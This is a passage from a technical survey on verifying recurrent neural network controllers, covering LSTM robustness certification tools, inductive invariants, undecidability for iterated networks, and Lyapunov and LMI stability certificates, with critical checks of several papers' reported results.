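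In the more ambitious application, speech, a network with two layers of 32 units recognised spoken digits from sequences of about 15 steps. The proof covered the conversion from sound wave to frequency features as well as the LSTM. With single planes, Prover certified 86 per cent of recordings at a noise level of −90 decibels and 70 per cent at −80. On a harder 35-word task, for a network with two layers of 50 units, it certified 75 per cent at −110 decibels and 46 per cent at −100 using weighted planes.

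These disturbances are very small. At −90 decibels, the noise is about 0.003 per cent of the loudest sample, roughly one rounding step of a 16-bit recording at full volume. No listener would notice it, and a microphone in a moving machine would pick up far more noise.

The largest network in these tests has four layers of 256 units and recognises human activities from recordings of a phone's acceleration and rotation rates lasting up to 6 seconds. Weighted planes certified more inputs than single planes at every noise level. The data resemble readings from a robot's motion sensor, but the network only classifies them into six activities, and its output doesn't control anything.

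### Splitting curved functions

Splitting also works for curved functions, though each split achieves less than it does for a ReLU, and the gap between the bounds shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The two lines around tanh on the range from −2 to 2 are 0.57 apart. Splitting at zero reduces this to 0.28 on each side. Splitting the positive side again at 1 reduces it to 0.08 between 0 and 1 and 0.04 between 1 and 2.

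*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called GenBaB, which first tries plain linear bounds. If these don't prove the property, GenBaB splits the range of one quantity inside the network, bounds each half, and continues with any half that remains unproved.

Unlike a ReLU, which splits naturally at zero, a product of two gates has no natural split point. GenBaB computes good points in advance by minimising the total gap between the upper and lower bounds on the two sides of the split, and stores them in a table. This is done once per network and took 761 seconds for an LSTM. To choose which quantity to split, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved during the first pass to estimate how much each split would improve the final bound. Splitting an LSTM's cell state helps bound both the tanh it enters and its multiplication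 by the forget gate at the next step.

The next table shows the number of proofs out of 100 cases, with a limit of 300 seconds for splitting. The first network classifies digits with noise of up to 0.01, and the other two classify small colour photographs with noise of up to 1/255.

| LSTM | Prover | Linear bounds, no splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 |
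| Photographs, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Photographs, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 |

Most of the improvement over Prover comes from better linear bounds, and splitting proves only two to five more cases. The photograph counts look worse than they are because Shi and colleagues had removed every case that a basic bound method could prove and every case where an attack succeeded. Still, splitting did far more for their image transformers, raising one count from 1 to 49. Perhaps the looseness in an LSTM's bounds is spread over so many products that splitting a few barely reduces it.

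### Flatter planes and finer divisions

At the 2026 AAAI conference, Lin and colleagues presented a different way of choosing the planes. The upper and lower planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a prism around the curved surface. Their tool, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. One is the prism's height at its centre, which determines its volume, and the other measures how far the planes' corners lie above or below their centres, as a stand-in for surface area.

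They argue that earlier methods lose precision by choosing each plane without regard to the other. However, no term or constraint in the formula they optimise connects the two planes, so the problem separates into one for the upper plane and one for the lower. The gain must therefore come from something else. It could come from the second term, which penalises steep planes, or from using the height at the centre instead of an average over random sample points.

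The gain on digits is large with one pair of planes per product. The table gives the share certified at a noise level of 0.012.

| Steps | Units × layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 × 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 × 2 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 × 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 128 × 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 × 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism took 11 to 22 per cent longer than Prover in these tests. It certified no more than 3 percentage points more than Prover on the two speech tasks, but 1 to 11 points more on film reviews for most noise levels.

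It also shrinks when both tools combine several planes per product. How finely the tool divides the rectangle then matters more. On the two-layer digit network at a noise level of 0.020, four triangles certified 20 per cent, four smaller rectangles 54 per cent, and sixteen rectangles 64 per cent, though the sixteen rectangles took about 1.7 times as much computation as the triangles. Lin and colleagues compare DeepPrism with Prover and RNN-Guard but not with GenBaB, which had already beaten Prover, so it's unclear whether DeepPrism or GenBaB performs better on LSTMs.

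### Star sets and the product rule

*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) extends star sets to LSTMs using the NNV tool. One network classifies speakers' vowel recordings from 12 features over 7 to 29 steps. With noise of 50 per cent of the mean value in every feature and step, the paper reports 74.86 per cent of sequences as robust, falling to 8.38 per cent at 90 per cent noise. It also reports that each full run over the test set took about one second, which would be remarkably fast.

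Their rule for multiplying two stars makes these results doubtful. A product of two values, each written as a centre plus a deviation, expands to

```
(c₁ + d₁)(c₂ + d₂) = c₁c₂ + c₂d₁ + c₁d₂ + d₁d₂
```

The printed rule multiplies the centres but copies the deviations without scaling them by the other centre, and it omits the last term. It also gives the result twice as many coordinates as its centre. For two numbers between 1 and 3, the true product ranges from 1 to 9. Even with the two copied deviations added together, the rule gives only 2 to 6, so the resulting set omits possible values and can't support a proof.

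The results also look inconsistent. At 50 per cent noise, the vowel network is robust on 74.86 per cent of sequences when every feature is noisy, but on only 68.21 per cent when just the first feature is. Noise in every feature includes noise in the first, so the network should not be robust on more sequences in that test unless the two tests used different noise sizes. The software may implement a better rule than the one printed in the paper, but the figures need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

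### From a classifier to a closed loop

All of these tests certify a classifier on a prescribed sequence, with no plant. For a closed loop, the calculation has to bound the plant state together with the hidden and cell states.

Linear bounds can do this in principle. Suppose a verifier has bounded h_t and c_t by linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances so far. The readout turns these into bounds on the action, and the plant's equations then give bounds on the next state and observation, still in terms of the same starting state. A linear plant adds no slack, but a nonlinear one needs enclosures for its sines and products, as the gates do. Replacing the bounds with separate intervals after each step would bring back the false alarms of the two-variable loop.

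A proof that starts in the middle of operation also needs a set of initial cell states. The interval example shows how wide the range of these states can become, without further information, in an LSTM with a forget gate near 1.

A controller must also keep the plant safe at every step, whereas a digit classifier only needs the correct class to score highest at the end. If the controller picks the highest-scoring action, the verifier must follow every action that could score highest. Loose bounds on the gates then widen the computed set of plant states, which widens the range of next observations and loosens the next gate bounds. The share of digits certified already drops noticeably between 4 and 7 steps, and the variable-length cart-pole task of Heess and colleagues runs for 350.

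GenBaB comes closest to what is needed, because it accepts any computational graph, including one that contains the equations of a physical system. Shi and colleagues used it on a single-step problem without memory, which combines a feedforward network that plans the output of power stations with the nonlinear equations for power balance and generation limits. It proved 22 of 23 cases, and an attack found a violation in the other. Without splitting, it proved only 16.

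The closed-loop methods of Hosseini and colleagues and of Zhang and Xu include a plant and memory, but their experiments use no gated policies.

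## Guarantees with no time limit

A controller with memory can behave well for ten steps and fail at the eleventh, with no change in what it observes. Suppose a policy keeps a counter m, which starts at zero, and pushes only once the counter has passed 9:

```
m_{t+1} = m_t + 1
u_t     = ReLU(m_t − 9)
x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t
```

If the position x starts at zero, it stays there through step 10, then moves to 1 at step 11 and to 3 at step 12. A proof that covers ten steps of this loop is correct, but it does not cover step 11. With a memoryless policy and a plant without disturbances, one step at rest would be enough to prove that the position never changes, because the same position would always produce the same action. With memory, the same conclusion requires the whole pair (x, m) to repeat.

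Many closed-loop tools are designed to verify behavior only up to a time limit. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which deals with memoryless controllers, defines the problem over a fixed number of steps T. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes tools such as NNV as fundamentally limited to finite horizons because approximation errors compound from step to step. That is true of a tool that only computes the next reachable set, but a proof can cover all time by showing that a system starting anywhere in a given set is still in that set one step later.

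An inductive invariant is a set that contains the start of every run and that no step leaves. The interval [0, 2] is one for the memoryless one-neuron loop. For a policy with memory, the set consists of pairs (x, m), and if every pair in it is safe, the loop is safe forever.

The set of all safe pairs is usually not an invariant. In the two-variable loop with a position limit of 1.2, for example, the pair x = 1, m = −1 is safe but leads to a position of 1.5. The difficult part is finding a smaller set that leaves out such pairs and still contains every pair the loop can reach.

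### Bounds that grow with time

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, built the tool RnnVerify around invariants for recurrent networks. Their running example has one recurrent unit:

```
h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + x_t),     h_0 = 0,     x_t between −3 and 3
```

The claim is that h stays below 16 for the first five steps. Unrolling would need five copies of the network. RnnVerify instead generates a candidate bound that depends on time, in this case that the stored value h_{t−1} is at most 3(t − 1). It then builds a feedforward "snapshot" network that takes the stored value and the time t as additional inputs. The size of this network does not depend on how many steps the claim covers.

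A feedforward verifier answers two questions about the snapshot:

1. Does the network preserve the bound? If the stored value is at most 3(t − 1), the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for the next step. The bound also holds at the start, where the stored value is zero.
2. Does the bound imply the claim? For t between 1 and 5, the new value is at most 15, so it does.

If the verifier finds a violation of the bound, the slope of 3 was too small and RnnVerify raises it. If the bound holds but doesn't imply the claim, RnnVerify lowers the slope. For a single unit, a binary search finds the best slope.

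The search is harder when a layer has several units, because each unit's bound depends on the others. Suppose a unit adds its own stored value, a neighbour's stored value and an input of at most 3, and the neighbour's bound rises by 3 per step. The unit's slope a must then satisfy a(t − 1) + 3(t − 1) + 3 ≤ at, or a ≥ 3t. A slope of 9 is enough for three steps, but 20 steps need a slope of 60, and no slope works for all time. RnnVerify uses a MILP to search for all of a layer's slopes at once, covering every step up to a limit T_max, and the feedforward verifier then checks the result.

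So the method still has a time limit, even though the snapshot does not grow with it. This is partly because the bounds start at zero and change by the same amount at every step. If the unit above kept only half of its stored value, h could never exceed 6, and the flat bound h ≤ 6 would hold forever because 0.5 × 6 + 3 = 6. RnnVerify can't express that bound. The smallest slope it could use is 3, which allows a stored value of 57 at step 20. Adding a constant term to the bounds would fix this particular example. In tests by Jacoby and colleagues, the tool proved fewer cases at longer horizons because the bounds kept growing while the neurons' values mostly did not.

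RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67 per cent) on six speaker-recognition networks of the design that Tran and colleagues later used. The rest were inconclusive. The median time was 5.4 seconds, the mean 49 seconds and the longest 5,701 seconds. Checking proposed bounds took 85 per cent of the total time.

The comparison with unrolling used a smaller network that RNSVerify could accept. RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds on a query over 180 steps, while RNSVerify had produced no result after 24 hours.

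Tran and colleagues later reported counterexamples to some of RnnVerify's proofs on a small network of this kind. In the original comparison, however, RnnVerify had agreed on every query with RNSVerify, which does not use invariants. The two groups may have tested different properties. Jacoby and colleagues ask only whether the second-placed speaker can overtake the first, so a switch to a third speaker doesn't count as a violation. This difference would not easily explain why RnnVerify still reported every case as robust when the noise was a hundred times larger.

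All of these queries are open-loop, with inputs that stay in a fixed range whatever the network does. In a closed loop, the plant state would also need time-dependent bounds, and bounding it separately from the memory ignores how the two depend on each other. The two-variable loop is stable, but no straight-line bounds on its position and memory hold through a fourth step.

### Growing and shrinking sets in a closed loop

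Hosseini and colleagues build on a 2023 invariant algorithm by Hosseini and Lomuscio to search for invariants over pairs of plant state and memory state. They use two searches. The first starts from the initial pairs and computes the set of pairs that the loop reaches at each step. If a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, the loop can't reach any new pairs, so that union is an invariant.

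The two-variable loop shows why this can work when boxes fail. Position x and memory m both start at the same value s, somewhere between −1 and 1, and at step 4 both equal −0.25s. Every pair at step 4 is therefore already in the set for step 0, so the search stops with a proof that the position always stays between −1 and 1. A search with boxes for x and m would never stop, because the boxes keep growing.

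Growing a set can also go on forever, even when the loop is safe. Suppose x starts between 0.9 and 1 and halves at every step, and the requirement is that x stays above −0.1. The successive sets are [0.45, 0.5], [0.225, 0.25] and so on. They never overlap, so none lies inside the earlier ones.

The other search starts from the entire state space and shrinks it. If the state space is [−1, 1], the halving loop reduces it to [−0.0625, 0.0625] after four steps. Every state in that interval meets the requirement, and so does every later state. The verifier then only needs to check the first few steps from the real starting set, which it can do directly.

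Shrinking fails when the loop has bad states that it never leaves, even if no real run enters them. The one-neuron loop doesn't move from any position below 0.5, so −2 stays in the set however many times the verifier applies the loop. Growing the set from [0, 2] instead succeeds in one step. For a recurrent policy, shrinking has to start with every hidden state, including infeasible ones. Shrinking works best when the effect of the initial hidden state fades, as it does under contraction.

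The algorithm runs both searches side by side and looks for a violation at each step. If neither search succeeds within a chosen number of steps, the result is "unknown". The algorithm can use either the recursive MILP or boxes, but a violation found with boxes doesn't prove that the real system has one. Testing whether one exact set lies inside another is harder than testing whether they overlap, because a solver can establish an overlap by finding one common pair, but containment requires every pair in the new set to be in an earlier set.

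### Cart Pole

Hosseini and colleagues tried this on Cart Pole, a balancing task in which the pole starts upright and the policy again receives no velocities. The pole's angle must never exceed a limit, and the cart must never move more than 1 unit from the centre. The searches could go up to nine steps deep, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. The table gives the time for each search in seconds, with the depth at which it ended in brackets.

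| Policy | π/40 | π/30 | π/20 | π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | 2.7 (2) | 2.3 (1) | 2.0 (1) | 2.3 (1) |
| 32 units | 41.3 (3) | time limit (9) | 7,571 (8) | time limit (9) |
| Two layers of 16 | 9.8 (1) | 5.3 (1) | 9.3 (1) | 11.7 (2) |

The paper reports that the two-layer policy keeps the pole balanced indefinitely at all four limits, and that the 16-unit policy violates all four. For the 32-unit policy, the search found an invariant at the tightest limit and timed out in two other cases. According to the paper, these are the first results on unbounded requirements for policies with memory.

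The verdicts are inconsistent, though. A pole that never leans beyond π/40 never leans beyond π/10 either, so the 41-second proof for the 32-unit policy at π/40 should also cover the looser limits in its row. Yet the search at π/20 ended at depth 8 without an invariant. In the printed algorithm, stopping early without an invariant means the search found a violation, which would contradict the proof at π/40. For the 16-unit policy, the violations at the three looser limits occur at step 1, so the tightest limit must also fail at step 1, but the table lists step 2.

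Three of the proofs for the two-layer policy come from the shrinking search at depth 1. As printed, the algorithm stops there only if the entire state space, including cart positions as far out as 4.8, already meets the requirement. The printed requirement also limits the angle on one side only. These may be mistakes in the paper that the code doesn't share, but the verdicts need an independent check before anyone treats them as safety results. The running times do suggest that searches ending within a few steps are feasible for small policies.

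The plant in these proofs is again a piecewise-linear approximation with no stated error, and the unknown error matters more when there is no time limit. In the one-neuron loop, positions between 0 and 0.5 don't change. Suppose the position in the real plant instead drifts down by 0.001 per step. Over ten steps, the model's position is wrong by at most about 0.01, so a ten-step proof with a slightly larger margin still holds. After 1,200 steps, a position that started at 0 has reached the unsafe value of −1.2. An invariant carries over to the real plant only if each step ends far enough inside the set to absorb the model's error.

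### Paths that come back

Some requirements are met only if something eventually happens, such as a pendulum swinging upright. A finite run can't refute such a requirement, because the pendulum might still get there later. Hosseini and colleagues refute it with a lasso, a path that never meets the goal and returns to an earlier pair of plant state and memory, so the loop can repeat the same circuit forever. In the one-neuron loop, a position of 0.25 never changes, so that single state refutes the claim that every run eventually gets down to 0.1.

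| Requirement | How to prove it | How to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | An invariant in which every state is safe | One finite run that breaks it |
| Eventually | A number of steps by which every run has met the goal | A lasso, or an invariant that excludes the goal |

The lasso algorithm, as printed, can report a lasso that doesn't exist. It computes the set of pairs that have avoided the goal at each step and reports a lasso as soon as the sets for two different steps overlap, but the shared pair may come from two different runs. In the halving loop, for example, suppose x starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and the goal is to get down to 0.1. The runs that have not yet met the goal fill the range from 0.1 to 1 at step 0 and from 0.1 to 0.5 at step 1. These ranges overlap, so the algorithm would report that some run never meets the goal, although every run does so within four steps. A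 correct search must require that a single run visits the same pair twice, which a MILP can express by setting two steps of one path equal.

In their pendulum test, Hosseini and colleagues asked whether the free end always reaches a height of at least 1 − ε, for four values of ε from 0.15 to 0.01. The policy sees the end's position but not its speed, and the search went up to 20 steps. Queries took 32 to 183 seconds for a 10-unit policy and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for a 20-unit policy. For a policy with two layers of 10 units, only the easiest query finished, in 8,626 seconds. Hosseini and colleagues identify the 10-unit policy as the worst performer.

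The printed algorithm can report a false lasso when the system starts from a range of positions, as the pendulum does. Anyone can check a reported lasso by following the single run from its starting state to see whether it closes into a loop.

### What no algorithm can decide

For piecewise-linear systems, an algorithm can always answer a question about a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues prove this by writing the question as finitely many linear constraints with finitely many binary choices, so a solver could try every combination. They also prove that no algorithm can answer every such question when the number of steps is unlimited.

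*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that narrow networks are enough to reach that limit. It studies x_{k+1} = N(x_k), where N is a fixed ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and no layer wider than four neurons, and considers whether some starting point in a given box leads to a target box. The network receives no external input after the start, whereas Bollig's undecidability theorem concerned networks that read a sequence of inputs. A closed loop without disturbances has the same form if the plant and policy are both piecewise linear.

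| Time limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T steps, with T counted as part of the problem's size | NP-complete |
| T steps, with only the digits of T counted | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

For an NP-complete problem, checking a proposed solution is quick, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The first two rows differ because of how problem size is measured. Adding three digits to T makes the problem only slightly longer to write down but multiplies the number of steps by a thousand.

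The proof uses a network that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts. If the network reaches the target box exactly when the machine halts, an algorithm that decides whether any given network reaches the box would also decide whether any given machine halts, so no such algorithm exists.

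To do this, the network has to store a tape of 0s and 1s in a single number. Binary digits won't work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and because the first digit jumps at one half, which a ReLU network, being continuous, can't reproduce. Bournez and colleagues therefore use an older device, base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, where 1 stands for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap leaves room for a ramp:

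```
first(x) = 1 + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4)
rest(x)  = 4x − first(x)
```

The symbols 0, 1, 1 become the digits 1, 3, 3, which make the number 31/64. The first formula gives 1, and the second gives 60/64, whose digits are 3, 3, so the network has read one symbol and moved along the tape. One coordinate holds the tape to the left of the reading head, another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third is working space.

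The fourth coordinate addresses a problem that earlier constructions left open. Almost every point in a starting box contains a digit other than 1 or 3 and so encodes no tape, but the network might still carry such a point to the target for reasons unrelated to the machine. The network can't first convert these points into valid codes, because any continuous map from a box into the set of valid codes is constant.

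The network checks each digit just before using it and raises a flag if the digit is invalid. The flag can never go down, and it must be zero in the target box. For example, a starting value of 1/8 has an invalid first digit, 0, so the flag rises to 1/2 at the first step and that point can never count as a solution.

Bournez and colleagues also consider questions with a tolerance, since practical verifiers have limited precision. The answer must be yes if some run comes within δ of the target and no if every run stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable otherwise. For networks of width 6 with tanh, sigmoid or most other common activation functions, the problem is still NP-complete when T counts towards its size.

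### What this means for one controller

Like Bollig's theorem, these results don't rule out a proof for a particular controller, and the two-variable loop had one after four steps. In practice, undecidability means that a search for an invariant may have to stop without an answer. Given enough computing time, checking one step after another will eventually find a safety violation if an exact model of the loop has one, but no comparable search is certain to end if the loop is safe. After an "unknown" at depth 9, the loop could therefore be safe or unsafe.

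The problem remains even when the network is fixed. Bournez and colleagues choose a universal machine, which can run any program, and obtain a single network for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting point.

Their construction is far from what a controller normally does. Each move along the tape multiplies differences between states by 4. After four moves, an error of 0.001 exceeds the gap between the two valid ranges, so a small disturbance would corrupt the computation. A 64-bit floating-point number holds only about 26 tape symbols. A controller on a chip has finitely many memory states, but 32 hidden units of 32 bits each have 2^1024 combinations, so this finiteness does not help in practice.

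Bournez and colleagues expect the question to become easier for networks that never amplify differences, but they leave this open, along with the case of trained networks. An invariant is also most likely to exist for a controller that damps disturbances. A Lyapunov function can play a similar role in proofs of stability. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) extends a Lyapunov-based framework to recurrent networks.

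An engineer can also obtain the invariant from the plant instead of searching for it in the complete loop. *Vancomycert* describes VerSAILLE, which begins with a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are allowed in each plant state. Once a theorem prover has shown that allowed actions keep the plant safe forever, a network verifier only has to show that the policy always chooses one of them. VerSAILLE has been demonstrated on aircraft collision avoidance.

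For a recurrent policy, the same check would have to cover every hidden state that might accompany each plant state. It would not need to track how the hidden state changes over time, but a single infeasible hidden state that leads to a forbidden action would make the proof fail.

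## Stability certificates for recurrent controllers

An invariant is easier to find if the analyst fixes its shape in advance. In the two-variable loop, V = x² − xm + 0.5m² halves at every step, so every ellipse V ≤ c is an invariant and the loop settles at zero. V is a Lyapunov function, a function that is zero at the desired state, is positive everywhere else, and falls at every step.

To extend this argument from the neuron-free loop above to a neural controller, control theorists replace each neuron with an inequality that its input and output always satisfy. They then look for a Lyapunov function V that decreases for every output the inequalities allow. This avoids computing reachable sets, and one such V proves stability for all time.

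### Two lines around a neuron

Suppose the two-variable loop passes its stored position through a tanh neuron:

```
x_{t+1} = x_t − 0.5 w_t
w_t     = tanh(m_t)
m_{t+1} = x_t
```

The output w always lies between zero and the input m, so w(m − w) ≥ 0. This is a sector inequality, because the graph of tanh lies in the sector between two lines through the origin, with slopes 0 and 1. ReLU satisfies the same inequality. In general, an activation φ lies in the sector [α, β] if

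```
(φ(v) − αv) (βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0      for every input v
```

A slope inequality relates the difference between the inputs of two copies of a neuron to the difference between their outputs. If the inputs of two tanh neurons differ by Δv, their outputs differ by Δw, which lies between zero and Δv, so Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0. Slope inequalities help prove that two runs approach each other, whereas sector inequalities help prove that a single run approaches its target.

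### From neurons to a matrix

In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) apply sector inequalities to a recurrent controller and its plant together. They first rescale each activation to lie in the sector [−1, 1]. For tanh, the rescaled output z = 2 tanh(v) − v satisfies |z| ≤ |v|, so v² − z² ≥ 0.

Let ζ be the augmented state, and let V(ζ) = ζᵀPζ for some symmetric matrix P with positive eigenvalues. The condition is that, for all values of ζ and z,

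```
V(ζ_next) − ρ² V(ζ) + λ_1 (v_1² − z_1²) + … + λ_n (v_n² − z_n²)  ≤  0
```

where each multiplier λ_i is positive and ρ is at most 1. The neuron terms are non-negative for the real network, so V(ζ_next) can be at most ρ²V(ζ).

If the plant is linear, ζ_next and v depend linearly on ζ and z, so the left side is quadratic in ζ and z. It is never positive exactly when the symmetric matrix that defines it has no positive eigenvalue. With the controller's weights fixed, the entries of that matrix are linear in the unknowns P and λ_i, so the condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). A solver can search for P and λ_i by convex optimisation, without splitting any neuron into cases.

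If the hidden state starts at zero, a solution proves that

```
‖x_k‖ ≤ √cond(P) · ρᵏ · ‖x_0‖
```

where cond(P) is the largest eigenvalue of P divided by the smallest. With ρ below 1 the plant state shrinks to zero exponentially, although it may grow at first. For the V above, √cond(P) is about 2.6.

The same calculation can bound the effect of a disturbance d on an error e that should stay small. The analyst replaces the condition's first two terms with V(ζ_next) − V(ζ) + ‖e‖² − γ²‖d‖². Summing over all steps cancels the intermediate values of V, so for a loop that starts at rest, the total of ‖e‖² is at most γ² times the total of ‖d‖². This is called a gain bound. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) concerns dissipativity, a wider family of properties that includes gain bounds.

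### A loop with no global certificate

The global condition has no solution for the tanh loop, even though the loop settles from any starting point. This is because the sector [0, 1] allows w = 0 for every input. The controller then never acts, so the position never changes and no V can decrease.

*Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. Its global LMI has a solution only if the loop is stable both when every neuron is replaced by its slope at zero and when every neuron outputs zero. There, the recurrent network models the plant and the controller is linear, but a linear plant with a recurrent controller gives equations of the same form.

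The failure for the tanh loop is at least partly due to the loop itself. The control can move the position by at most 0.5 per step, so a start at x = 100 needs about 200 steps to come back. An exponential guarantee would require the distance to halve within the same number of steps from every start, but this loop takes longer from more distant starts.

A certificate does exist for a limited region. While the stored position m stays between −1 and 1, tanh(m) is at least 0.76 times as large as m, so the neuron lies in the narrower sector [0.76, 1]. In that range, each step reduces V to at most 0.56 of its previous value. Every point in the ellipse V ≤ 0.25 has m between −1 and 1, so a run that starts inside the ellipse stays where the narrower sector is valid. When the memory starts as a copy of the position, the certificate covers starting positions up to 0.71.

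A larger ellipse can be certified, but with a slower guaranteed decrease in V. In the ellipse V ≤ 2.5, m can reach 3.2, where tanh(m) is only 0.32 times m, and the guarantee is only that V falls to at most 0.75 of its value at each step.

La Bella and colleagues' second regional theorem automates this narrowing. It gives each neuron a parameter h and uses the range of inputs in which the output is at least h/(h + 1) times the input. Their algorithm tries a series of values for h, solves an LMI for each, and keeps the best ellipsoid. If the loop is stable when each neuron is replaced by its slope at zero, some h works, although the certified region may be small.

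Their other theorem compares each activation with a saturation function, which copies its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. For tanh, the two differ by at most 0.24 times the input. This theorem needs only one LMI, but a larger one. La Bella and colleagues also used Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check their sector inequalities for particular activations, because the constants come from numerical calculations.

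### How quickly memory fades

A certificate about the target does not directly say how long an initial hidden state keeps affecting the controller. For this, take a recurrent cell with one unit:

```
h_{t+1} = tanh(0.9 h_t + o_t)
```

If two copies of the controller receive the same observations but start from different values, each step reduces their difference to at most 0.9 times its previous size, because the slope of tanh is at most 1. This property is called contraction. After 44 steps, less than 1 per cent of the initial difference is left, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097.

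If the observations of the two copies also differ, by at most ε at every step, the difference in hidden state after k steps is at most

```
0.9ᵏ |h_0 − h'_0| + 10 ε
```

The factor 10 is 1/(1 − 0.9). A system is incrementally input-to-state stable if it satisfies a bound of this form, with one term that decays over time and another that depends only on the difference in inputs.

D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, give a matrix test for networks of the form x_{t+1} = f(Ax_t + Bu_t), where f applies an activation to some components and leaves the others unchanged. The test uses a matrix Ã, which is A with each row multiplied by the largest slope of its activation. The network is incrementally input-to-state stable if some matrix P, with positive eigenvalues and no cross terms involving a nonlinear unit, makes every eigenvalue of ÃᵀPÃ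 − P negative. For the one-unit cell, P = 1 works because 0.81 − 1 is negative.

P can't have those cross terms because the slope inequality bounds each neuron separately and doesn't determine the sign of the product of two neurons' differences. This restriction can exclude useful terms, such as −xm, which proved the two-variable loop stable. In a stacked history, however, the register's slots only copy values and count as linear, so P can have cross terms between them. D'Amico and colleagues show that their class includes a one-layer network that reads past inputs and outputs, as well as echo state networks, whose internal connections are random.

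The LSTM and GRU do not fit this form because of their products. La Bella and colleagues credit Bonassi and co-workers with separate conditions for both. A calculation for a single GRU unit shows what such a condition demands. Let a be the weight of the old hidden state in the candidate, and let b and c be its weights in the reset and update gates. Differentiating the update shows that the unit contracts, for bounded observations, if

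```
|a| (1 + |b|/4) + 2 |c| < 1
```

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the update gate's weight c must be less than 0.25. The GRU that Wang and colleagues constructed correctly fails this test, because its candidate doubles the old value before applying tanh and its memory never fades.

For an LSTM whose gates depend only on the observations, a difference in the cell state is multiplied by the forget gate at each step. If that gate stays at 0.99, reducing the difference to 1 per cent takes 459 steps. The difference is much harder to bound if the gates also depend on the hidden state. In the earlier interval example the cell state could reach 56, so a small change in the forget gate could change the next cell state by 56 times as much. A large cell state also makes tanh(c) almost flat, which limits how much that change affects the hidden state, but a condition that bounds each factor separately doesn't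 account for this.

### A finite history in place of a recurrent cell

Contraction allows an analyst to replace the recurrent cell with a feedforward policy, with a known bound on the error. Suppose a policy stores the last 44 observations and recomputes the hidden state from them, starting at zero each time. The true hidden state 44 steps earlier was between −1 and 1, so the starting error is at most 1, and contraction shrinks it to less than 0.01 over the 44 steps. If the readout multiplies the hidden state by 3, the action is wrong by less than 0.03.

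A verifier can then analyse the finite-history policy with a disturbance of up to 0.03 added to its action. A safety proof for this disturbed system also covers the system controlled by the recurrent policy. The error doesn't build up over time because each recomputation uses the observations that the recurrent policy received.

But the replacement makes the problem bigger, because it needs 44 copies of the cell for each action and stores 44 readings instead of one hidden value. A cell that halves differences at each step would need only 7 copies. The method therefore suits policies whose hidden state loses old information quickly, and these cannot solve every task. In the reaching task of Heess and colleagues, the target appears only in the first of 80 observations. A hidden state that contracts by 0.9 per step would retain 0.02 per cent of the difference between two targets by the end,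 and a readout that amplified this signal would also amplify noise.

Fading memory also doesn't make the closed loop stable. In the linear two-variable loop, the stored position loses its initial value after one step, but if the controller pushed back by twice the stored position instead of half, the oscillations would still grow by 41 per cent per step. Contraction of the policy assumes that both copies of the policy receive the same observations, but in a closed loop different memories produce different actions, which lead to different observations. The condition therefore has to cover the plant and the policy together.

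### Training inside the stable set

A finished controller may fail the check, so Gu and colleagues enforce the condition during training. Their method updates the controller by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights to increase the expected reward. After each update, it projects the weights, moving them to the nearest ones that satisfy an LMI, so every controller used during training has a certificate.

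The projection is harder than checking a fixed controller because the condition multiplies P by the controller's weights, and both are now unknown. Gu and colleagues replace the nonconvex terms with linear bounds built around the P from the previous update. The resulting convex set contains only controllers that satisfy the original condition, though not all of them. It always contains the previous controller, so the projection always has a solution. The first P comes from a classical method for designing linear controllers.

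The experiments covered six plants, and each controller had as many tanh activations as hidden units. The last column describes a recurrent policy trained without projection.

| Plant | State variables (observed) | Hidden units | ρ | Unconstrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linearised | 2 (1) | 16 | 1 | some runs diverged |
| Pendulum, nonlinear | 2 (1) | 16 | 1 | some runs diverged |
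| Cart-pole, linearised | 4 (2) | 16 | 0.98 | some runs diverged |
| Two-link arm, one motor, linearised | 4 (2) | 16 | 0.98 | some runs diverged |
| Car steering, linear | 4 (2) | 16 | 0.98 | converged, more slowly |
| Power grid with 10 generators, linearised | 20 (10) | 20 | 0.98 | some runs diverged |

Gu and colleagues' projected policies converged in every test and reached high rewards after a few projection steps. Over three training runs per task, the unconstrained policies ended with lower rewards on the cart-pole, the arm and the power grid.

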